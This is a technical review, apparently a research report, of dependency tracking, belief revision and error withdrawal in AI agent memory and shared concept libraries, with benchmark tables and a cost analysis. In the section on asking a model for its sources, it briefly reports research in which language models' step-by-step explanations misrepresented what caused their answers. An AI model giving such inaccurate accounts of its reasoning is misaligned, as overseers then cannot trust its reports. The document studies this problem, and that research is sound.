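| Method | Correct answer after repair | Of these, wrong again on repeating the request | Correct both times, out of 150 | Model calls per case |
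|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 94 | 5.70 |
| Language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 102 | 9.80 |
| Rollback that repeats nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 117 | 24.01 |

Rollback corrected more answers than the model's own repair plan and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But more than a quarter of its corrections did not last, so it got fewer cases right both times. Repeating nearly every step gave the most lasting repairs but took over four times as many calls.

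Most of the returning errors came from cases where the agent had failed to replace an old record with a new one. Rollback corrected the answer in 32 of these 34 cases, but the error returned in 25 of them. The whole test also happened to have 34 returning errors. A likely reason is that the new value was still available in the conversation, so the agent could answer correctly once, but the value had not been written to memory, which a repair aimed only at the current answer does not need to do.

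Rollback did not have this disadvantage with two other models. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, 9.1% of rollback's corrections failed when repeated, compared with 10.8% for the model's own plan. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 6.1% and 19.6%. The two methods corrected almost the same number of answers with Gemini, and rollback corrected more with Qwen.

Readers of a concept store will use the same entries to answer many different questions, so lasting repairs matter more there than correcting a single answer. Selective replay suits an urgent question, but the store would still need to rebuild the rest later.

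### When one sound source is not enough

Rollback's test for independent support is lenient because one sound source is enough to keep an item. Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel plan that fixes both a destination and a budget. If the source for the budget is faulty but the source for the destination is sound, Rollback keeps the whole plan.

In the example store, the rule would withdraw nothing after the loss of both P1 and P4. C1, C2 and C3 would stay because they also rest on P2, P3 and P5 respectively. Those three premises are sound, but none is sufficient alone, and the store would still recommend the drug. In the tests, the rule kept 141 of the 143 stored records it examined. Rollback corrected four more answers without the rule, so the rule probably kept some errors. However, it also reduced model calls by about an eighth and kept all the sound records, compared with 98.6%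 without it.

MemTX and Tether make the opposite mistake of treating every source as necessary. Doyle's justifications avoid both errors by recording which sources are sufficient together.

StateGraph, which has no such record, prompts a language model to judge the remaining support when a source fails. Wang and colleagues require this support to be current, independent of the failed entry and sufficient for the whole claim. A model that applied this standard correctly would withdraw C2 after the loss of P1 and P4, because P3 reports only what the trial found. If an entry has no other support but depended only weakly on the failed source, StateGraph marks it uncertain instead of withdrawing it. When the researchers replaced these rules with one that withdrew every entry the change reached, over-withdrawal rose from 5.2% to 25.0%.

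### Separating detection from repair

An entry can be wrong after a change because the system failed to detect that it was out of date, or because the system detected this but wrote a wrong replacement. *MemShift* measures the two failures separately. Its test data are 12 months of simulated e-mails, messages, calendars, contacts, tasks and notes for imaginary people. From these, a language model derives 48 items about each person. Most are simple facts, such as an employer or the date of an appointment. Six depend on the person's own definitions, such as "important contacts", which might mean people who attended at least five one-off meetings in the last 90 days.

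The share of changed items that are correct afterwards is:

Update = (1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

Here *m* is the share of changed items that the memory did not mark as out of date, *r* is the share of re-derived items that are correct, and *a* is the share of the other changed items that are correct anyway. One of these other items can be correct because a new record happened to prompt a fresh derivation.

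For example, after a change of definition, the model Qwen3.5-9B re-derived only 6.7% of the affected definition items correctly. In a memory that never marked items as out of date, 7.5% were correct. A memory that missed a fifth of the changes would score 0.8 × 6.7 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 6.9%, slightly better than the 6.7% for one that detected every change.

Suppose a program replaces the model and calculates each value exactly. Then *r* is 100% and *a* is 61.8%. A memory that missed a fifth of the changes would score 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 61.8 = 92.4%, and one that detected them all would score 100%. Detecting every change rather than none changes the score by *r* − *a*, which is −0.8 points with Qwen's own re-derivation and 38.2 points with exact calculation.

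### When a definition changes and no record does

One simulated person first defines an active project as one with at least one open task, which makes Beacon, Delta Migration and Horizon Audit active. The person then redefines it as one with a task created or updated in the last 14 days. Beacon's task was last updated in June and Delta Migration's in August, so a week later only Horizon Audit qualifies.

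The new definition changes no task records, so a memory that checks only for changed records does not detect it. *MemShift*'s reference memory can also keep a *key* for each item, which records the state of the item's sources, the version of the definition and the model that wrote the item. If any of these changes, the memory re-derives the item. Here the key correctly triggered a re-derivation, but Qwen's new list contained Beacon, Delta Migration, Horizon Audit and a fourth project, Garnet, while exact calculation gave only Horizon Audit.

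Over all the items that differed from their original values after a redefinition, the results were:

| How the memory works out new values | Correct without a key | Correct with a key | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B re-derives them | 26.9% | 27.1% | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B writes programs to calculate them | 45.0% | 70.4% | 25.4 points |
| Exact calculation | 64.7% | 91.6% | 26.9 points |

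Qwen did much better on the simple facts than on the definition items, which require finding all the relevant records and counting them. The same was true of the three other open-weight models in the study.

The scoring probably understates the value of noticing a change. An item counts as correct only if the memory returns the right new value, so flagging the old value as out of date earns no credit. In the example store, a reader who learns that C3 is no longer reliable can look for other evidence or ask a specialist instead of acting on a wrong recommendation, even if nobody has written a replacement.

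P1 also serves as a definition of "adequately powered". If someone raised its threshold from 100 participants to 150, C1 would become false for a trial with 140, even though P2 had not changed. The store could detect this change because P1 is an entry with a dependency edge to C1. If the threshold existed only in the instructions to the model that wrote C1, the store would also need to record the version of those instructions.

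### Programs and stronger models

Having Qwen write a program for each definition worked much better than having it calculate the values itself. With a key, the programs gave correct answers for 69.3% of the changed definition items after a redefinition, compared with 6.7% for Qwen's own re-derivation. Qwen writes only one program for each version of a definition, without seeing any of the person's records, and the memory reruns it if a record changes.

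The programs failed mostly by returning wrong values. Sending Qwen the error messages from crashed programs got more of them to run but did not repair more items. After deletions, the programs did 15.1 points worse than Qwen's own re-derivation on the simple facts, mostly because they returned values for records that no longer existed.

Programs also need structured data and a definition precise enough to calculate from. In the example store, a program could work out C1 from a participant count and a threshold, but it could not decide whether a guideline should recommend a drug.

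A stronger model can work without programs if it is given enough of the records. In the main tests, the model received a selection of records of up to 6,000 tokens. For some definitions the selection always contained every relevant record, but for "close friends" and "VIP senders" it never did. When the selection was complete, Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly re-derived 94.4% of the definition items that had changed after someone revised the records, compared with 91.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36.8% for Qwen.

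In *MemShift*, giving Sonnet every record as structured fields raised its accuracy on changed definition items from 50.0% to 91.8%, close to the 97.3% of exact calculation. Each re-derivation took up to 44,357 tokens. Qwen reached only 7.1% with the same kind of input, so it was limited by its ability to do the calculation, not by missing evidence.

When Claude models wrote the definition items, adding a key raised accuracy on those items by 30.3 to 38.8 points, even without programs or exact calculation. The small gain with Qwen is therefore due to the model being small, and tracking changes helps more in a store with capable writers. But a writer with a short context might not fit all the records for one definition, which typically ranged from about 1,900 tokens for active projects to 38,500 for VIP senders.

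One way to save tokens is to postpone recomputing values until someone asks a question. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) presents StateMem, which marks values as doubtful when their inputs change and has a language model recompute them when it answers. In one version, the model lists every point in the conversation that bears on the question, then applies the current rules to the latest inputs. It must never quote an old derived value. Waiting avoids rebuilding entries nobody reads, but the answer still depends on how well the model does the calculation.

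### Records that arrive after the entry

The results so far used a key that covers whole sources, such as the entire calendar. It missed almost nothing but re-derived over 99% of unchanged items, because every source received new records between tests. This amounts to rebuilding the whole memory at regular intervals.

*MemShift* also tested a narrower key that covers only the records the model cited when it wrote the item and closely related ones, such as other messages in the same thread. This key missed 16.9% of the changed items after revisions to the records and 32.4% after redefinitions. It includes the version of the definition, so it caught all 222 changes that the redefinitions caused directly, but it then missed later changes to 54 of those items, as well as changes to other items.

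Most of the misses involved records that became relevant only after the model had written the item. Suppose a person must attend five one-off meetings to count as an important contact, and Ben has attended four. The list of important contacts does not cite his meetings. When he attends a fifth, he belongs on the list, but no dependency edge connects the list to the new meeting. Database researchers call this the *phantom* problem. *MemDerive* (2026), another test of agent memory, calls such a change implicit because no arriving record mentions the entry it affects. Items can also go out of date without a new record, for example when a meeting passes out of the 90-day window.

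Citing sources more carefully in an entry cannot prevent this, because some of the relevant records do not exist yet. In the example store, an entry stating that every published trial of drug D found a benefit would depend on all the trials found so far and on the absence of any others. Doyle's out-lists can express that absence with a node such as "a trial of D found no benefit", but whoever adds a new trial has to connect it to that node.

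A store could instead save the search behind the entry, such as "all trials of D", and re-derive the entry whenever a matching record arrives or changes. *MemShift* tested this kind of key on the definition items, and the key missed none of the changes. However, it also flagged 53.1% of the unchanged definition items after revisions to the records and 64.5% after redefinitions, because a new record often matches a search without changing the result.

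## Whether reasoners know what their beliefs rest on

Lean records dependencies automatically, but in a store of prose entries, whoever writes an entry has to report them. Critics of Doyle's approach doubted that people can do this and argued that they don't need to. Researchers have recently begun to test whether language models can.

### Foundations and coherence

On the *foundations* view, a person should hold a belief only while it has well-founded support, as in Doyle's and de Kleer's systems. On the *coherence* view, a person should keep a belief, regardless of its history, as long as it fits with their other beliefs, and should change their beliefs as little as possible when they have to give one up.

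When the example store loses P1 and P4, it no longer holds any reason for C2, the claim that drug D lowers blood pressure. On the foundations view, the reasoner must then retract both C2 and the recommendation, C3. There is a case for keeping both on the coherence view, because nothing left in the store contradicts either of them.

The best-known formal theory in the coherence tradition is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and defines three ways to change the set. *Expansion* adds a sentence. *Revision* adds a sentence that may conflict with existing ones, and removes enough of those to keep the set consistent. *Contraction* gives up a sentence without adding one. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors 1992, first published in 1990) gives the example of discovering that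 a measuring instrument has malfunctioned. The mixed-up patient records behind P4 are a similar case.

The AGM theory of belief revision requires each change to be as small as possible, but often more than one change qualifies. Someone who believes A and B, and must stop believing that both are true, could drop either. The theory therefore ranks sentences by *epistemic entrenchment*, which is how unwilling the person is to give each one up, and the person drops the less entrenched sentence first. Belief revision became a separate subject in the mid-1980s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists Doyle's truth maintenance systems among its origins.

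### The case against keeping reasons

In Doyle's summary, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argues in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely remember why they believe something. Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France but could not say where they learned it, and it would be absurd for them to stop believing it for that reason. Harman's principle is that a person may keep a belief unless they have a special reason not to.

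Harman also pointed to experiments in which people kept a belief after losing all the evidence for it. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two such experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers then explained that they had chosen the scores at random in advance. Participants understood and accepted this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability more highly than those told they had done badly.

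In the second experiment, other students watched the test and the explanation, and they also kept their false impressions of the participants. When the researchers also discussed how such impressions persist, participants' false beliefs about themselves generally disappeared.

Harman took such results to show that people do not keep track of what justifies what. These experiments do not fully fit that reading, because the participants had just heard what their impression was based on and why that basis was worthless. A more likely explanation is that, while they still believed the score, they thought of other evidence for it, such as a time they had judged a friend's mood correctly, and they kept that evidence after they stopped believing the score. A store can go wrong in the same way if authors write new entries to explain a false one without recording the connection.

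Gärdenfors's main objection was that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and he thought the benefits far too small to justify the effort. In his view, reasons seldom fail, so most beliefs would remain justified even if nobody kept records.

He also argued that a ranking by entrenchment already contains the reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then gives up the belief about the rain. Whether the belief about the hat survives depends on how the person ranks two other statements:

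- "Either it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat." This rules out his wearing the hat in dry weather.
- "Either it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat." This means that he wears the hat if the weather is dry.

If the statement that rules out the hat in dry weather ranks higher, the person gives up the belief about the hat along with the belief about the rain. The ranking therefore shows that the belief about the rain was the reason for the belief about the hat.

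### Doyle's reply

Doyle conceded that his system is a poor model of human thinking, but he had built it to be useful, and he thought people might prefer a program that reasons differently from them if it gives better results. He also saw no need to choose between the two views, because a justification can express Harman's principle. C2 could have a justification with an empty in-list and "someone has directly challenged C2" on the out-list. It would then stay in if P1 and P4 were lost, and go out only when someone directly challenged it.

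That would be a bad default for a shared store. A person who has held a belief for years has usually had many chances to find out that it is wrong, but an entry in the store may have caused no trouble only because nobody has tested it. Checking for coherence also wouldn't help a reader who sees only C3, C2 and P5, because they agree with one another even after P1 and P4 have failed.

Doyle noted that Gärdenfors had not estimated how much computation either approach needs, and compared the two himself. If all out-lists are empty, the time to update beliefs after a change of reasons grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much more slowly. If any out-list is not empty, the worst case is exponential. A known way of storing an entrenchment ranking needs space that grows exponentially with the number of basic beliefs, even if the ranking never changes.

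But the ranking has to change, because new evidence affects how firmly a person should hold many beliefs, and the theory did not specify how to update it. Doyle argued that if a ranking contains all the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date should take about as much work as keeping the reasons. The people using the system would also find reasons easier to supply. For a researcher who finds the registry study, recording that P4 supports C2 is much easier than re-ranking every statement the study affects.

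People also rank beliefs by several standards, such as how recent or probable a belief is and how much authority its source has. These standards often conflict. Doyle compares combining them to combining voters' preferences, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing the latter satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions.

People also lacked a satisfactory way to recover reasons from a ranking. The best available definition counted one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first always meant giving up the second. This definition fails whenever a belief has alternative supports. For example, it counts neither the trial nor the registry study as a reason for C2, because C2 survives the loss of either one.

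*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, which answered a question Doyle had left open. Equivalent theories can still differ in how much work they take to use. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that the usual coherence reading of AGM is untenable because it ignores the difference between derived and non-derived beliefs. A concept store makes the same distinction, between conclusions and premises.

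Doyle's reply establishes that recorded reasons are worth having if they are correct. It does not show that a reasoner can report them correctly.

### Asking a model for its sources

Choudhary cites research from 2023 in which language models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented what had caused their answers. In other experiments from that year, researchers removed parts of the written reasoning and the answer stayed the same.

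*Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary's study of a knowledge graph built from cancer papers, tests a more specific kind of report. For each item the model added to the graph, it had to write a *receipt* listing the source statements that supported the item. Like one of de Kleer's labels, a receipt can contain several sets, each of which is supposed to be enough on its own to support the item.

According to a receipt, an item should survive a deletion if at least one of its sets is intact. Choudhary tested this by showing the model only the remaining evidence and asking five times whether it would still reach the same item. The item counted as surviving if at least four answers were yes, lost if at most one was, and undecided otherwise.

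Choudhary tested two deletions. One removed the 61 retracted papers, and the other removed every statement that used a particular type of relation, as if someone had found that relation to be unsound. The model, Claude Sonnet, had written two kinds of item that needed testing. A *merge* treats two names as the same thing, and a *summary* describes a group of related items in a few sentences. The percentages leave out undecided items:

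| Deletion | Receipt for | Number affected | Receipt correct | Wrongly kept | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | Merge | 21 | 68.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Retracted papers | Summary | 7 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Unsound relation | Merge | 29 | 84.6% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Unsound relation | Summary | 25 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 0% |
| Retracted papers | Each sentence of a summary | 62 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
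| Unsound relation | Each sentence of a summary | 124 | 87.6% | 4.1% | 8.3% |

The receipts for whole summaries failed largely because of their format. The model gave the support for each sentence, but the program stored these sets in one list and treated each set as enough to support the entire summary. Suppose an entry in the example store said, "T was adequately powered. D lowers blood pressure." P1 and P2 support the first sentence, and P4 alone supports the second. If {P1, P2} and {P4} were listed as alternatives for the whole entry, the program would keep both sentences after withdrawing P1, because {P4} would remain.

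Asking for a separate receipt for each sentence solved most of this problem. It also let the cleanup remove individual sentences, so 33 of the 35 affected summaries could stay in some form. The request also changed the model's writing, from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging 7, and most of the new sentences rested on a single source statement. The results read less like summaries, but a concept store would benefit from entries that each make one narrow claim.

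The main deletions affected only a few summaries, so Choudhary repeated the test with ten random sets of papers. The original receipts then wrongly kept 41.3% of 109 summaries and 18.1% of 238 merges. In a graph of US Supreme Court opinions, receipts were again more accurate for merges (80.0% and 76.2%) than for summaries (43.8% and 12.5%). When Claude Opus 5.5 built the cancer graph, its receipts wrongly kept 8.3% of summaries after the retractions and 50.0% after the loss of the relation. A better model may therefore write better receipts, but every error in Opus 5.5's summary receipts after the loss of the relation left outdated material in place, which readers are unlikely to notice because nothing disappears.

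Imperfect receipts were still much better than none. After the retractions, current software left 28.0% of test searches contaminated. Following all the receipts cut this to 0.8%, and deleting every affected summary as well cut it to 0.4%. Most items in the graph were links that a program had inferred by fixed rules, so their dependencies did not rely on the model's account of its own reasoning.

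### Why rebuilding does not reveal the reasons

Another way to find out what a source contributed would be to rebuild the graph without it and compare the two versions. When Choudhary tried this, removing the 61 retracted papers changed 6,248 items. But two builds from the same 300 papers differed in 29,475 items and had no summaries in common, because the model makes different choices each time.

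The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the retracted papers from ordinary variation, although it could in a database. With a language model, the store has to prompt the model for its reasons when the model writes an entry, and test them one entry at a time.

### Extracting dependencies from conversation

People discussing a problem seldom record what each claim rests on. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer these dependencies from the conversation. The model reads each turn and classifies what the speaker is doing, such as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis or undermining an earlier claim. An ordinary program then updates a map of the claims and their supports.

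Given the true dependencies, the program correctly identified everything that depended on a withdrawn claim in all 4 questions about a conversation between engineers and all 64 about a set of medical and financial case files. Checking only the claims that depended directly on the withdrawn one gave the complete answer for 1 of the 4 and 13 of the 64.

These perfect scores show that the program follows links correctly, which is the easy part. GPT-4o, now an old model, also answered all 64 questions correctly when He and colleagues showed it only the relevant chain, and 61 when they showed it the whole file. Like MemTX and Tether, the program ignores alternative supports, so it would flag C2 and C3 if P1 were lost.

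The model was very good at recognising when one fact replaced another. In a test with explicit edits to a set of premises, GPT-4o noted a removal in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. Classifying the engineers' conversation was harder, and even with the most helpful prompt, the best of four models labelled 63% of the turns completely correctly. On the four turns where a claim's status changed or a new possibility came up, no model labelled more than half completely correctly.

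Neither test measures how well a model connects a conclusion to its premises. In another of the conversations, a product manager mentions that her team's documents are short, and two turns later she chooses software for editing them. She never says that her choice depends on the length of the documents, so He and colleagues added that link. Tether's writer missed about a third of the dependencies that users stated explicitly after the verdict. A store should therefore prompt authors for justifications when they write an entry, and treat dependencies inferred from a discussion as provisional.

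In long, open-ended conversations, the complete system helped mainly where a speaker had revised something. Averaged over five models, it scored 0.249 out of 1 on questions affected by a revision, compared with 0.202 for an ordinary search of the conversation. On questions unaffected by revisions, the system scored 0.347 and the search scored 0.353.

### When revising conclusions lowers accuracy

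Acting on dependencies does not always help. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) describes a system for answering questions that require facts from several documents. The system reads one paragraph at a time and keeps a list of conclusions, each citing the sentences that support it. It uses this list only to decide what to read next. In a final call, the model answers the question from the original sentences, without the conclusions.

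In a variant called dependency repair, conclusions also have links to the earlier claims they depend on. When a claim changes, extra calls to the model revise the conclusions that depend on it. Diehl and Lim compared three versions on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The scores measure how many words the answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and question set | No repair | Repairs made but discarded | Repairs applied |
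|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 72.6 | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| Haiku 4.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 70.2 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 52.0 | 51.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 74.1 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 74.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, MuSiQue | 57.5 | 54.3 | 56.2 |

Dependency repair lowered the score in five of the six comparisons, and four of the drops were statistically significant. Scores were also lower when the system made the same calls but discarded the results, so the revisions themselves probably didn't cause the drops. Applying the revisions instead of discarding them raised the score in four of the six cases, although only the gain for Haiku on MuSiQue was significant.

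The loss seems to come from some other part of the procedure. Repair used different prompts and was limited to ten calls per question, so it may have interfered with choosing what to read, much as recording dependencies seemed to distract the weakest writer in the Tether tests. A store could avoid some of this by handling repair and dependency recording in separate calls.

The tests also provide little evidence about conclusions that other people rely on, because the final answer never directly used the conclusions the system reached while reading. Ignoring them often helped. For example, when asked who the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, was, the system reached a wrong answer while reading. But the paragraphs it had collected named his mother, Eleanor de Bohun, and her sister Mary, and the final call used them to give the correct answer, Mary de Bohun.

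In a larger test that required searching 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 21.2 points higher when it answered afresh from the collected text than when it answered while reading, and Haiku scored 6.9 points higher. When a question needs only a few paragraphs of evidence, returning to the premises can be safer than repairing a conclusion drawn from them. This becomes impractical when the evidence no longer fits in the model's context.

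### Influence that leaves no record

*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes *explicit dependence* from *implicit influence*. A conclusion depends explicitly on a premise if it has a record of that premise, which lets the store find and withdraw the conclusion. But a premise can also influence a summary, later writing or a model's internal working state without leaving a record. Deleting the premise and following its recorded dependencies will not remove that influence.

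Suppose someone reads C1, the claim that trial T is adequately powered, and later writes an entry describing T's research group as careful. The entry cites the group's published methods, and its author may sincerely believe that nothing else mattered. If the store then withdraws P1 and C1, the entry remains and may lead the next reader to trust another of the group's trials. The justification would not reveal C1's influence, even if the author gave it honestly. Students in the debriefing experiments likewise could not simply discard what they had inferred from a false score.

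Zhang suggests that a system could either rebuild the affected material from evidence that does not depend on the failed premise, or return to a state saved before anyone used that premise. These are research proposals that Zhang has not tested. Either remedy would require the store to record which entries a writer had in view, which is a broader record than a justification. Withdrawing all of those entries would remove many sound ones, so it would be better to recheck them.

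A model's training also influences what it produces, but no receipt records that influence. Choudhary's test measures whether the model would still produce an item, not whether the remaining sources support it. If the model learned from its training data that two names refer to the same protein, it may still merge them after losing every source for that claim.

Choudhary tried to reduce this problem by hiding the model's earlier conclusion and asking an open question about whether two names meant the same thing. The model then accepted more merges, apparently because it relied on how the names looked and what it already knew. The share of merges that receipts appeared to wrongly remove rose from 10.5% to 26.3% after the retractions, and from 3.8% to 22.2% after the loss of the relation. A person would have to compare the items with the remaining sources to learn which merges the evidence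 supported. Choudhary has prepared materials for this check but has not carried it out.

Some causes lie outside the model. During Choudhary's study, the software that called the model received a message about a usage limit and saved it as the model's answer to 1,123 prompts. Two of the resulting graphs contained nothing from the papers, although their summary statistics looked normal. Testing receipts would not have revealed the error, because the test assumes that a saved answer came from the model. A much simpler rule revealed it by stopping the program from saving an empty graph built from non-empty papers.

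## What tracking would cost in a concept library used by short-context reasoners

A *concept library* is a shared store of definitions and methods for reasoners who each have too little time or context to learn a subject from the beginning. One reasoner writes an entry, another uses it to write a further entry, and over many rounds the group may reach an understanding that no member could have reached alone. But each reasoner has to take most of what it reads on trust, so thousands of later entries can depend on an early mistake.

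### Where the idea comes from

Ought (2018) considers factored cognition particularly hard to apply to problems that people usually solve by learning concepts over a long period. It gives the example of explaining in 15 minutes what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. A person who has never studied the subject can't learn enough in that time, and neither can copies of that person who start from the same point. Similarly, a student halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up ideas and rules of thumb from earlier exercises, and people with 15 minutes each would have to write all of that down for one another. Ought was not sure how to do this, but suggested starting with precise statements of what the relevant parts of the textbook mean, which later workers could consult.

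Much of this work builds on Paul Christiano's HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies without limit. HCH has no library, because each answer goes only to the copy that asked for it. A wrong answer can therefore spoil the answers that depend on it, but it cannot affect unrelated questions.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes several additions that would make such a system more like a library. One is to save answers and reuse them when the same question comes up. Another is to keep each *workspace*, the page that holds a question, a worker's notes and the answer, so that others can improve it later. If someone changes an answer, the system marks the workspace that used it as stale, and another worker revises that workspace. This is a form of truth maintenance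 with a person doing each re-derivation.

Recording dependencies is easy in that system because each answer belongs to the question that prompted it. In a library, any reader can use any entry, so the dependency records need another source. Ought also prefers data that workers cannot change in place. If a change can affect distant work without passing through the worker who asked for it, each worker's goal is less clear. A shared library would have to accept this difficulty.

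Ought also noted that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of calls to workers. If each call has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of 100 calls fails is 63%. Ought suspected that repeatedly improving saved workspaces would help, but left open how much.

Eric Drexler approaches shared knowledge from machine learning. In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), he argues that machines, like people, need to write things worth keeping as contributions to collective knowledge. He proposes that they write in graphs of *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent meanings) instead of sentences. *QNRs* (2021), his full report on the idea, describes large collections of these graphs that would serve as both a literature and a memory that machines can search by association.

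*Language for Intelligent Machines* does not discuss how to withdraw errors. Drexler's essay *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* recommends comparing overlapping entries to find faulty ones, then marking or correcting them. Since many agents would rely on the same store, one revision could change what all of them do without retraining.

But that revision would not change entries that agents had already written from the old version. A graph of meanings might link drug D to condition H, but the link would not show which evidence led someone to recommend the drug, so the library would still need justifications.

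One reader objected in a comment on the essay that a capable learning system would keep much of its complicated knowledge outside the readable graph. Correcting the graph would then leave some of the system's beliefs unchanged. Drexler replied that agents would need their own opaque skills for tasks such as driving, but that these would complement the shared store rather than replace it.

### Three ways to record dependencies

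Suppose a reasoner opens 50 entries while writing a new one and relies on five of them. The library could log every entry the reasoner opened, have the reasoner list the ones it used, or test whether the reasoner would reach the same conclusion with each entry removed in turn.

**Logging** needs no calls to a model. Ought already planned to record what information each worker had at each step. A log is more complete for short-context reasoners than for people with long memories, because a worker who starts each task fresh cannot be influenced by an entry it read last month, except through training or something else it has opened. But 45 of the 50 edges are false, so withdrawing an entry later will affect many others that never relied on it.

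The library can shorten the log by hiding text until a reasoner needs it. In Ought's design, a worker can receive a *pointer*, a label that stands for some text, and pass it on without opening it. The worker's decision then cannot have depended on the hidden text, so the log can omit that text.

**Asking** reasoners for their sources produces far fewer false edges, but reasoners forget sources or group them wrongly, as Choudhary found with receipts. Recording dependencies also increased token use by 21% for Tether's writer. At that rate, an entry that takes 5,000 tokens to write would need about 1,050 more.

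**Testing** checks what the reasoner does instead of relying on what it reports, but removing one source at a time misses alternative supports. C2 survives the loss of C1, P3 or P4 alone, so it would seem to depend on none of them. Finding the real structure requires removing sources in combination. There are 31 ways to remove one or more of five sources, and about 10<sup>15</sup> ways for 50. A language model's answers also vary, so each test may need several runs, and the model may fill a gap with what it learned in training.

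The following table gives rough costs for 10,000 entries, assuming that one test takes 5,000 tokens and runs only once.

| Method | Extra cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Log all 50 entries opened | 40 MB of storage | Marks sound entries as affected |
| Ask which entries it used | 10.5 million tokens | Leaves out sources or groups them wrongly |
| Remove each of the 50 in turn | 2.5 billion tokens | Misses sources that can replace one another |
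| Remove every combination of the five it reported | 1.6 billion tokens | Misses sources that the reasoner did not report |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to combine logging and asking. The survey separates what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion, since a false note can cause an action without supporting anything. It calls the connection between a source and a claim a *candidate* link if content may have passed from one to the other but nobody has recorded whether it supports or undermines the claim.

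A library could treat the five reported sources as justifications and the other 45 as candidate links. When a premise fails, the library would withdraw conclusions that have lost their justifications and queue those with only a candidate link for checking. It could reserve resource-intensive tests for entries with many dependents. How well this would work is uncertain, because none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets catalogued by Wang, Zhang and colleagues evaluates a complete chain of provenance.

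### An illustrative budget

The figures here are invented, except for the size of an edge, which comes from Tether. A library with 10,000 entries and five dependency edges per entry has 50,000 edges. At 80 bytes each, they take up 4 MB.

Checking the entries after a withdrawal takes much more computation. Suppose a core concept has 4,000 direct and indirect dependents, and rechecking each one takes 5,000 tokens. Rechecking them all takes 20 million tokens, 40% of the 50 million needed for the whole library. A program can mark all 4,000 as doubtful almost immediately, so readers get a warning before the checks finish.

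Early cutoff, the method that lets Lean stop rebuilding when nothing has changed, could reduce the number of checks. Suppose the concept has 20 direct dependents, each with 199 further dependents. If rechecking shows that 15 of the 20 need no changes, the library can clear the warnings on everything that relied only on those 15. The total is then at most 1,015 checks, or about 5.1 million tokens.

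The budget also depends heavily on whether edges record what reasoners used or what they read. Suppose each new entry draws on earlier entries chosen at random, and one entry turns out to be wrong. A later entry can depend on the mistake by citing either the original or any of its dependents, so the number of affected entries grows faster and faster. If the wrong entry was written when the library had 5,000 entries and each entry has five edges, the expected number affected when the library has doubled is about 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, including the original. With 50 edges each, the same formula gives 2<sup>50</sup>, far more than the library holds. Growth instead stops accelerating once roughly a tenth of the library is affected, because almost every new entry then cites an affected one. About 4,500 of the 5,000 later entries become dependents.

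| | Five entries used | 50 entries read |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the library | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Storage | 4 MB | 40 MB |
| Dependents of the wrong entry | 31 | about 4,500 |
| Tokens to recheck them | 155,000 | about 22.5 million |

Logging everything makes the cascade about 145 times larger for this ordinary entry, but at most 2.5 times larger for the core concept, because 4,000 of the 10,000 entries already depend on that concept. Real entries mostly cite others on the same subject, which would limit both cascades somewhat. But a library that withdrew every entry its reading logs linked to an error could still lose a large part of a subject after almost any correction.

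### How lost edges add up

Missing edges cause the opposite problem. If 2% of edges are missing, a chain of six edges has an 11.4% chance of being broken, by the formula that applied to Tether and MemoRepair, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup>. If each of the core concept's 4,000 dependents were linked to it by a single six-edge chain, about 460 would stay in use after the concept was withdrawn.

In those two tests, losing 5% of edges led to error rates of 5.8% for Tether and 61.8% for MemoRepair. Chain length explains most of the difference. MemoRepair's results fit the formula with *d* at about 19.

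An agent that misses a withdrawal may still check an object before publishing it, so Tether's error rates understate the share of broken chains. Without dependency links, the agent published 61.9% of the objects with upstream failures. Dividing Tether's error rates by 61.9% gives the approximate share of broken chains, which fits the formula with *d* at about 1.9. Neither team reported *d*, so both values are calculated here from the published error rates. The two tests also measured different things, so the comparison is only approximate.

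To miss no more than 1% of affected entries, a library with dependency chains six edges long could lose at most about one edge in 600. With chains of 19 edges, the limit would be about one in 1,900. No test of self-reported dependencies in ordinary prose has shown accuracy close to either level.

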